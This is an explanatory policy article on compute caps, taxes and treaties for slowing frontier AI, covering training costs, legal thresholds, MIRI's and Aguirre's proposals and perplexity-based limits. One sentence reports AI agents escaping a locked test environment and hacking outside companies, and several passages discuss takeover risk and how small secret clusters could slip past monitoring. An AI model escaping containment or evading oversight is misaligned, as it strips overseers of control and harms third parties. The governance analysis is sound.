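# Should frontier AI training be made expensive on purpose? Compute limits, their economics and the price of consumer hardware

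## What would it mean to make frontier training expensive on purpose?

A frontier AI model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. Training one takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which companies perform on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Some researchers and politicians want governments to restrict that computing power or raise its price to slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Their proposals include legal ceilings on the size of a training run, taxes on chips and limits on new data centers. The companies that make memory for AI chips also make it for phones and computers, whose prices have risen since 2025, so a limit on AI might make those devices cheaper again.

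Frontier training became expensive without government intervention. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, once forecast that high costs, a limited supply of chips and the difficulty of coordinating thousands of processors would soon slow the growth in training compute. But the growth continued, and Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the industry, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has increased about fivefold a year since 2020. Companies have so far been willing to pay, so a policy of making training expensive on purpose would have to raise costs enough to change that.

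### FLOP, training, research and inference

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a job, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training.

Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a model. In the main stage of training, the software predicts pieces of text called tokens, measures its error and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. As a rule of thumb, this stage takes six FLOP per parameter per token. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 50 trillion tokens needs about 3×10^26 FLOP, a three followed by 26 zeros. Later training adds to the total.

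The final training run of a released model accounts for a small part of a developer's spending on research compute, which also covers experiments, failed runs and unreleased models. Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, 9.6% of it on the final runs of released models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings. The shares of FLOP may differ from these shares of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

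Inference is running a finished model to answer users or do work. OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

A developer pays for research and training before the new model earns anything, so the money comes from investors, a parent company or sales of earlier models. Inference costs rise with use, and customers cover some or all of them through subscriptions or a price per token. Developers often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab use chips owned by their parent companies.

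### What one run costs

The price of a rented training run is the number of chips, times the hours they run, times the hourly rent per chip. A run that uses 100,000 H100s for 100 days takes 240 million chip-hours. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 per H100 per hour in mid-October 2026. At that rate, the run would cost about $660 million.

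The number of FLOP is the chip-hours multiplied by 3,600 seconds per hour, the chip's peak speed, and the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. Chips fall short of peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Denain and Wu assume that the main stage of training achieves between 15% and 35% of peak speed. The $660 million in the example buys about 3×10^26 FLOP at 35%, but only 1.3×10^26 at 15%.

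The rent is uncertain as well. The median advertised rate in the same week was $3.53 an hour, which would raise the bill to about $850 million. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* gives a rate of around $2.35 for one-year contracts signed in March 2026, which would lower the bill to about $560 million. Newer chips do more work for the money. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists the B200, a later Nvidia chip with more than twice the H100's peak speed, at $3.68 an hour in April 2026. If the B200 also ran at 35% of its peak speed, the training run could cost under $400 million.

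These totals exclude salaries, data and earlier experiments. But $660 million is modest compared with what the leading developers now spend. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### The largest runs so far

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a public estimate. Epoch AI puts it at about 5×10^26 FLOP, some 25 times the usual estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Repeating the run on H100s would cost about $1.1 billion at the October 2026 rental price and 35% of peak speed.

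Published cost estimates are lower. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. Those estimates spread the purchase price of the hardware over its working life and count only the share used during the run. A company that rents the hardware also pays for the owner's profit and for any price increase caused by a shortage in the rental market.

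Developers have probably completed larger training runs than Grok 4's since. At fivefold growth a year, a run twice that size would have followed within about five months. Outsiders cannot easily check, because many developers no longer publish their training compute. Epoch AI has had to infer it for some models from their scores on standard tests, and a regulator would have trouble using such estimates to decide a company's legal position.

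A developer can make its training runs much larger without buying more chips. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. If it had used all of them for one training run at 35% of peak speed, it would have matched Grok 4's total training compute in about ten days. In practice, it couldn't do this because it needed many of the chips to serve customers.

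### Four levers

Governments could push up the cost of training in four ways, which act on different parts of the calculation above.

**A cap on quantity** sets a legal maximum on the FLOP used in a training run or research program, or on the number of chips in one cluster. Developers who stay under the cap are unaffected, and no one can pay for permission to exceed it.

With **a tax**, the government adds a charge to chips, data centers, computing time or AI output, and companies decide for themselves how much to use. A 50% tax on rented computing would raise the cost of the example run from $660 million to $990 million if cloud companies passed on all of it. No company would have to cancel a run, and whether one did would depend on how much it expected the model to earn.

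A rule could limit how a company divides its compute. A developer might have to keep research below some share of its total and use the rest to serve customers or work on safety. If the limit were a quarter, OpenAI would have had to halve its research compute in 2025, though it could have kept all its chips. The rule would need a clear distinction between research and inference (running a model), but the two overlap. Developers run finished models to generate training data for new ones. They also use reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts many tasks and the software strengthens whatever worked. Most of the computing in reinforcement learning consists of running the model, which looks much the same on the chip as answering customers.

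Governments can **restrict supply** by limiting who may buy chips, how many chips factories may sell, or where anyone may build a data center. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed an agreement under which only countries with a certified system of AI regulation could import advanced chips. The paper treats access to chips mainly as a reward for accepting oversight, but the same controls could also limit the total supply.

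A cap on training runs affects only the few companies able to approach it, while a tax on chips or a limit on their supply affects everyone who uses them, including hospitals, banks and universities, because the same chips are used for training and inference. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. More than half of the burden of a general chip tax could therefore fall on users who were not training frontier models, unless the law exempted them.

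### Why a cap also raises costs

A cap on training makes permission to train scarce, which gives that permission a price. Suppose a government allows a fixed total of large-scale training each year and issues permits that companies can trade. On the assumptions of the example, 10^26 FLOP costs about $220 million in rent. If the permits run out and the next company in line would pay up to $500 million for another 10^26 FLOP, it will offer up to $280 million for the permit. A company that keeps its permit forgoes that money, so the full cost of the computing rises from $220 million to $500 million. A tax of $280 million per 10^26 FLOP would, in principle, have led companies to do the same amount of training.

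Most caps under discussion would apply the same limit to every training run and leave nothing to trade. Under such a cap, a developer that wants a better model from the same number of FLOP has to spend more on researchers, data and small experiments. The amount it would pay to have the limit relaxed slightly is what economists call the limit's shadow price. Nobody bills the developer for this amount, which rises as its ambitions move further beyond the cap.

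These policies differ in who gets the money. A tax brings revenue to the government, as does a cap if the government auctions the permits. If it gives the permits away, the first holders receive the gain. When governments restrict the supply of chips, the prices for buying and renting them rise, so the gain goes to whoever already owns or makes them. A chip company might therefore prefer a supply limit to a tax, even if both led to the same amount of training.

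### The thresholds already in law

Several laws set compute thresholds, measured in FLOP, that trigger extra duties but don't cap how much compute a developer may use. According to Belfield, legislators use training compute as an early, rough sign of capability and risk because people often discover what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers of such models since August 2026. The Commission may restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, but not because of its size alone.

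The American thresholds are ten times higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish information about each new model when they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold and is due to take effect in January 2027. At the federal level, President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and Congress has not passed a replacement.

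Training Grok 4 took about fifty times the compute of the European threshold and about five times that of the American one, and no law prevented it. At the example's rent and efficiency, a run reaches the European threshold after about $22 million and the American one after about $220 million. The extra duties also cost money, though Belfield expects them to be a small fraction of the cost of development.

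The way developers count training operations would matter far more under a hard limit. The recommendations in the *Issue Brief* of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers founded, allow two methods. A developer can enter the model's design into a formula, or multiply the days of chip use by the chip's peak speed. Taken literally, the second method gives 8.5×10^26 FLOP for the example run, nearly three times the number of operations the chips performed. That difference hardly matters when a high count only means filing a report, but under a cap it could decide whether the run was legal. The Forum would also leave discarded versions of a model out of the count. A cap that followed this advice would miss much of the research compute on which OpenAI spent most of its budget in 2024.

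### The companies that any limit would act through

Limits look enforceable mainly because only a handful of firms make the hardware. Nvidia's chips provided over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the rest. Apart from Huawei, which relies on a separate Chinese supply chain, nearly all of these designers depend on one manufacturer, TSMC, whose factories are mostly in Taiwan. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor and is now the most expensive part of an AI chip. They also supply the memory in phones and computers, which is why the AI boom affects ordinary shoppers. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

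## Why might dearer compute slow dangerous capabilities?

The case for raising the price of compute, or rationing it, depends on four premises:

1. Dangerous capabilities take a great deal of compute to develop.
2. Developers use less compute when its price rises or a law limits it.
3. Nothing else quickly makes up for the compute they give up.
4. People use the extra time to reduce the danger.

Advocates' concerns include AI systems that help people build biological weapons or attack computer networks, and systems that escape their developers' control. Many worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything, because losing control of it could be permanent.

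### Where the argument could fail

The history of AI supports the link between compute and capability. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train top models grew 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years, and capabilities grew with it. But a limit on future training can't remove the dangers existing models pose. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The link between compute and capability would no longer hold if a small laboratory found a far more efficient way to train models, or if a narrow model could do serious harm with little compute.

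Companies usually buy less of something when it costs more. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors facing bills of hundreds of billions of dollars and uncertain returns will scale up in smaller steps, checking what each step earns before paying for the next. So far, though, rising costs haven't stopped the growth in training compute. A developer that expects a model to earn tens of billions of dollars won't cancel it over a few hundred million. felipecalerof's blog post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* adds that companies will pay more for compute as AI improves, so a fixed tax will deter them less over time. A cap avoids this problem, but a company might evade it by splitting into several firms, each with its own allowance.

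Better training methods are the most obvious substitute for compute, because they produce the same capability from fewer FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that these improvements would soon make any fixed limit outdated, and they want experts to revise it regularly. Faster chips also weaken a tax by lowering the cost of each operation. However, developers find most training improvements through experiments that need compute, so a limit on all research compute could slow those improvements too. The limit would slow them much less if small experiments were enough to find large improvements.

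Extra time helps only if someone uses it well. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026 by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, gives an example in which full-speed development carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover and strict US safety regulation cuts this to about 40%. These figures are illustrative guesses, and they assume that companies spend some of the time and computing power on safety, for example on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If companies merely sold more AI in the meantime, or if another year of safety research achieved little, the delay would bring few benefits.

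Competitors could also shorten the delay by catching up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. A limit in America alone could therefore delay dangerous capabilities by about a year, while an agreement with China could delay them much longer.

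In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith disputes the common view that this race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supposes that the risk of extinction is 50% if one country races alone and 10% if neither does. Racing while the other country holds back would then add 40 percentage points to a country's own risk of extinction, so each country has good reason to hold back if it believes the other will too.

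### Why compute and not something else?

Compute is easier for governments to restrict than researchers, data or ideas because it depends on physical objects. The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes this case in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks). Anyone can copy software at almost no cost, change it instantly and send it across a border. AI chips are expensive, hard to make and easy to count, and Aguirre compares them to enriched uranium. Unlike uranium, chips can also have built-in controls, which could confirm a chip's location or stop it after a licensed amount of work. Since so few companies make the chips, a government could check compliance through them without inspecting every office that uses AI.

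A regulator can also estimate compute before a model exists, but can test the model's abilities only once it does. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that such tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of. They would use test results to adjust the compute limit, but wouldn't rely on them to trigger it.

The disadvantage is that FLOP are a poor guide to what a model is for. Aguirre acknowledges that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He doubts that a compute limit would prevent AI capable of serious social disruption unless the limit were quite low. A low limit would also restrict many harmless projects.

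### Slowing the leaders or stopping the spread

Limits on compute can have two aims. One is to slow the leading developers, so that the most capable models arrive later. This matters most to people who fear losing control of AI, since the most capable models would probably pose that danger first. The other aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading to many more companies, governments and criminals. This matters most for preventing deliberate misuse, because each additional group with such a capability might use it.

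A moderate price rise affects poorer developers first. A 50% tax on just the $660 million final run in the example would cost Anthropic only about 3% of what it spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A start-up that had raised exactly $660 million would have to find more money or train with a third less compute. A 50% tax on all computing could cost Anthropic nearly $5 billion a quarter, but a leading developer with large revenues and willing investors could still keep going for longer than most of its rivals.

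A compute cap, by contrast, holds back the leaders while smaller companies catch up. felipecalerof warns that this could make some risks worse, because more developers would end up with similar capabilities.

Expensive training also does little to stop an existing model from spreading. Anyone who steals its parameters, or downloads them after the developer publishes them, pays only for inference. Competitors can also train a cheaper model on a better model's answers, a practice called distillation. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to distill or steal.

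### Who wants limits?

Most leading advocates want to limit the quantity of compute, which would raise costs as a side effect. Aguirre proposes international caps on the compute used to train a model and on how fast it runs, mainly to prevent superintelligence. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, wants an international agreement that could postpone superintelligence for decades. Carlsmith describes its proposal as a treaty aimed purely at halting further progress, with the United States and China both in favor. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's recommended scenario, has the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. For the United States alone, the group suggests limiting the share of compute that companies spend on making their models more capable. felipecalerof would combine a cap on research compute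 with a tax just below it, but isn't sure that slowing down will ever be wise.

Many people at the AI companies support a more cautious step. Employees of the leading developers published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on July 28. Its signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The page listed 1,171 names at first, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324.

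The signatories write that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that capabilities could then grow too fast for people to understand or control the results. Society may need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

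The statement doesn't mention compute, taxes or caps, and it doesn't ask anyone to slow down now, so a person could sign it and still oppose every limit on compute. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a count from the first day, when about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement was too soft and understated the chance that AI will destroy civilization. He also thought security measures would be useless against an AI that could rapidly improve itself.

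In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on AI companies to coordinate their pace themselves. The lawmakers thought this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### What delay would cost

If advanced AI could cure diseases, delaying it would mean more deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), although his earlier work helped draw attention to the dangers of AI. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing aging. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation and could die either from the operation or from waiting.

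His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would give them 1,400 years by holding everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the chance that AI kills everyone is *x*, launching raises average life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

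The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the original 40, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%. The calculation also leaves out future generations and the possibility of waiting until AI is safer. When Bostrom allows for waiting, the best delay in most cases is between zero and a few years, but it is longer when the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

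Delay would also postpone gains in wealth. Suppose AI would add one percentage point a year to growth in a world economy worth more than $100 trillion. A one-year delay would leave output about 1%, or over $1 trillion, lower in every later year. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from speed, because they have less to lose and often less time to wait. He also says a pause could backfire, for example by causing a recession or moving development to less careful countries.

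Carlsmith replies with his own calculation. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Even if safe superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, a year's delay would be worthwhile for people alive today if it cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If the goal is the long-term survival of civilization, he puts the threshold closer to 0.1 points, his rough estimate of the yearly risk of other disasters on that scale. He thinks safety research could easily achieve such reductions each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

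The two philosophers use almost the same death rate, about 170,000 a day or 62 million a year. They disagree mainly about how much weight to give future generations and how long safety research would keep reducing the risk quickly enough. Both calculations count against a long delay that produces little progress on safety. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom is harsher on Bostrom's argument and calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom, who is 58, worries about being killed by AI before turning 65.

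### When a month is worth most

The value of a delay depends on when it happens. felipecalerof uses the term "critical window" for the period just before a capability becomes dangerous, when preparation helps most. Researchers can then experiment on models that closely resemble the ones they fear, and use those models to speed up their own work. An extra year with GPT-2, OpenAI's much weaker model from 2019, would have taught them little about today's systems.

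Suppose the critical window would last from January to December 2028. A six-month pause in 2027 would move it to July 2028 through June 2029, but researchers would still have only 12 months inside it. They might have less, because chips and training methods would keep improving during the pause and developers could advance unusually fast once it ended, an effect known as an overhang. Halving the speed of progress throughout the window would instead give researchers 24 months.

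Bostrom also thinks extra time is most useful once AGI exists, because he expects safety research to progress fastest in the first weeks and months after that, when researchers can test the real system. He often favors reaching that point quickly and then pausing briefly before releasing AGI widely. The AI Futures Project would start slowing down sooner, at about the time AI can fully automate programming. Its members' median estimates for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether aggressive limits would be worthwhile today.

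A constant limit on compute fits this idea poorly. The AI Futures Project finds that holding research to a fixed share of a company's compute adds most of its delay while capabilities are still relatively low, when extra time is less useful. A tax or cap would therefore have to tighten as the danger approached, and a regulator might not recognize the critical period even during it. Prolonging that period also gives thieves more time to steal the most capable models and competitors more time to match them.

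## How would a hard cap on training runs work?

MIRI's Technical Governance Team has drafted a treaty that would impose a hard cap. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop large training runs worldwide, for decades if necessary. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

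### The rules in MIRI's draft

The rules would depend on the size of the training run. Anyone could carry out a run below 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to declare the run, get approval in advance and let inspectors monitor it. The inspectors could also pause the run. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal.

A separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which follows the main stage of training (pretraining). In post-training, developers use reinforcement learning and other methods to turn the text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that can carry out long tasks. Without this ceiling, a developer could keep making an existing model more capable.

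People could keep using any model that existed before the agreement, however large its training run, and could post-train it up to the ceiling. New general-purpose models would probably be weaker than the best old ones at first, since the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is about one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The draft also suggests exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

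Researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute, so the coalition would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Developers of monitored models would probably have to use an approved list of methods that predate the agreement. Scher and colleagues compare these limits to existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research. But those weapons require physical materials that governments can control, while an improvement in AI may begin as a few lines of mathematics or code.

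A council led by the United States and China would govern the agreement and could change the thresholds. It might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had spent years successfully solving problems in their field, experts agreed that the methods worked, and governments had strong controls against misuse.

### Why the line is below today's frontier

MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but a dangerous model might be impossible to contain by the time anyone could test it. A developer is also less likely to cross a compute limit by accident than a capability limit.

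The difficulty is choosing where to set the cap. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a model's error in predicting text falls as its training compute rises, but that error is a poor guide to whether the model could help build a weapon or automate AI research. The formulas also assume that methods and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly.

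MIRI believed that existing models weren't yet dangerous in the sense it cared about, so it wanted to keep new ones below their level as a precaution. It compared the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff, where a driver who has almost no idea how far away the cliff is should brake immediately. When MIRI wrote this, AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out that their models gave novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI was aiming to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

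MIRI also expected the treaty to take one or two years to come into effect, during which training methods would improve. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and it thinks the recent rate is much faster. After two years at the slower rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that needed 9×10^24 FLOP at the start. That exceeds the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4×10^24) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5×10^24), which MIRI describes as near-frontier models.

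The fog comparison supports caution, but it could be used to defend a cap of 10^23 or 10^25 about as well as one of 10^24. MIRI says it isn't committed to the exact figures and acknowledges that too low a threshold would sacrifice a huge amount of value. Practical concerns narrow the range somewhat. The monitoring threshold has to be high enough that hobbyists don't cross it in ordinary computing, while a higher threshold for the ban would be easier to enforce because larger clusters are easier to find.

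### What sixteen chips could do

To make secret training harder, the draft would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI calculates that a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take 730 days on them. It calls a run that long unprecedented and thinks authorities might notice it.

The calculation is correct for chips that run at peak speed without a break. Sixteen H100s perform at most about 1.6×10^16 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 10^24 operations take about 63 million seconds, or roughly 730 days. At a more realistic 40% of peak speed, they would take about five years. The lower thresholds give much less protection:

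| Limit in MIRI's draft | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s at peak speed | Time at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval and monitoring required | 10^22 | 7 days | 18 days |
| Ban on larger post-training | 10^23 | 73 days | 6 months |
| Ban on larger training runs | 10^24 | 2 years | 5 years |

The owner of a legal 16-chip cluster could secretly pass the monitoring threshold in under three weeks, using computing that would rent for about $20,000 at October 2026 prices. Exceeding the post-training ceiling would take six months, but this may be the more serious weakness because the owner could start from a powerful model that someone else had already trained and published.

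Training at 8-bit precision could halve all these times, because an H100 works about twice as fast at that precision. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit precision when they estimate the cost of training runs.

MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't monitor clusters this small reliably. Larger secret clusters would be easier to find but far more useful. A developer with 1,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. The chips would cost roughly $31 million at the 2025 price, which many governments and companies could afford.

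### Aguirre's much higher caps

In the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, Anthony Aguirre gives example limits of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP/s for running one. At the rent and efficiency in the earlier example, a training run at his cap would cost about $2.2 billion, compared with about $2.2 million for a run at MIRI's cap.

The second limit equals the peak speed of roughly 100,000 H100s. Aguirre counts all the computing that could affect a given output. Thousands of agents working together on one problem would therefore count as a single system, since each depends on the others' results. Conversations with unrelated customers would count separately.

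Aguirre counts fine-tuning and data preparation toward the training total. If a small model learns from a larger one's answers, the larger model's training counts too, so a developer couldn't use distillation to get around the cap. Like the Frontier Model Forum, however, he leaves out trial models that people examine and discard. A company could therefore use many times the capped amount of compute on failed attempts without breaking the cap.

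In the example, the US government would first ask companies to stop any new run above 10^27 FLOP. The request would also cover foreign companies that do business in the United States or use chips made there. Within about a year, companies in the United States would have to register every run above 10^25 FLOP. Clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep computing. An international agency would later set the limits. It could lower them as training methods improved, or raise them if developers could show that more powerful systems were safe.

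Both MIRI and Aguirre want to prevent superintelligence, but their caps on training compute differ by a factor of a thousand. At the threefold annual improvement MIRI cites, that gap equals more than six years of progress in training methods. Neither cap is based on an estimate of how much compute superintelligence would need, because no reliable estimate exists. MIRI set its cap well below the training compute of the leading models and added strict limits on research. Aguirre set his at twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4 and relies on an agency to lower it in time.

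A cap as high as Aguirre's might not restrict some leading developers at all. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said on December 4 that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Anthropic could have used ten times the compute to train any of those models and stayed within Aguirre's cap. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and Anthropic now recommends a regulatory threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

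The disclosure is also troubling for agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that unmonitored chips may soon be enough to train dangerous models, if they aren't already. A commenter in the same thread replies that the largest Claude models may have used more than 10^26 FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, a secret cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about eight years to perform even 10^26 FLOP. The danger becomes more immediate if methods keep improving or someone hides a much larger cluster.

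### How inspectors would check compliance

The coalition would first have to find the chips. New ones would be easier to track because inspectors could follow them from the factory. To find chips already in use, Scher and colleagues propose combining supply-chain records, mandatory reports, electricity data, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. The United States and China would each be free to investigate independently, since neither would trust the other's assurances.

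Inspectors would then have to work out what the chips were doing, starting with whether they were training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first. Tamper-resistant controls on the chips, which the coalition would still have to develop, could later replace some visits and let the chips be used safely for more purposes. Aguirre thinks that software updates could add many of the checks to existing chips, but that robust protection would require new generations of hardware.

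Research is harder to inspect. The authorities would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and look for unapproved methods in the training runs they monitored. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research, so governments could plausibly keep track of most of them. Doing so would put an entire profession under close surveillance, and a few researchers who shared an idea privately might still escape notice.

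Inspectors might also mistake reinforcement learning for ordinary customer use. MIRI acknowledges that the rules for counting FLOP need more precise definitions. The Frontier Model Forum's two counting methods can give results that differ almost threefold.

If inspectors found a violation, the coalition would begin with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans, and could then take unspecified further steps to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues believe their system would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025. That judgment is more convincing for frontier-scale projects, which need thousands of chips, than for small clusters. They also warn that advances in AI would make the system less effective, and acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

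### Capping a measured capability instead

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit based on how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that progress in prediction is central to progress in AI. He published OpenAI's measurements on November 22.

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower values mean better predictions. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, known as log-perplexity or pretraining loss, which is about 0.69 in this example.

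*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the central passage of the proposal. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when models reach a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI. Developers might be allowed to pass a limit once there is a successor to today's tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning.

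A perplexity limit has an advantage over a compute cap because it accounts for better pretraining methods. A developer that halves the compute a model needs can build a better model under the same FLOP cap, but under a perplexity cap it would only reach the same limit with less compute. Developers can also use scaling laws to forecast a model's loss from smaller experiments, so they would have some warning before exceeding the limit.

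Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, developed the idea on November 30 in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would let the limits rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it. For now, they propose a voluntary commitment, without the enforcement that a legal cap would need.

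### What perplexity misses

Perplexity measures only what a model learned in pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though GPT-5.2 was much more capable.

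In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tries to measure how much progress would continue under a cap. Among models with downloadable parameters and the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of downloadable models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading companies, but if it does, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. A cap would also encourage developers to put more effort into post-training, which might make progress faster than the historical figures suggest.

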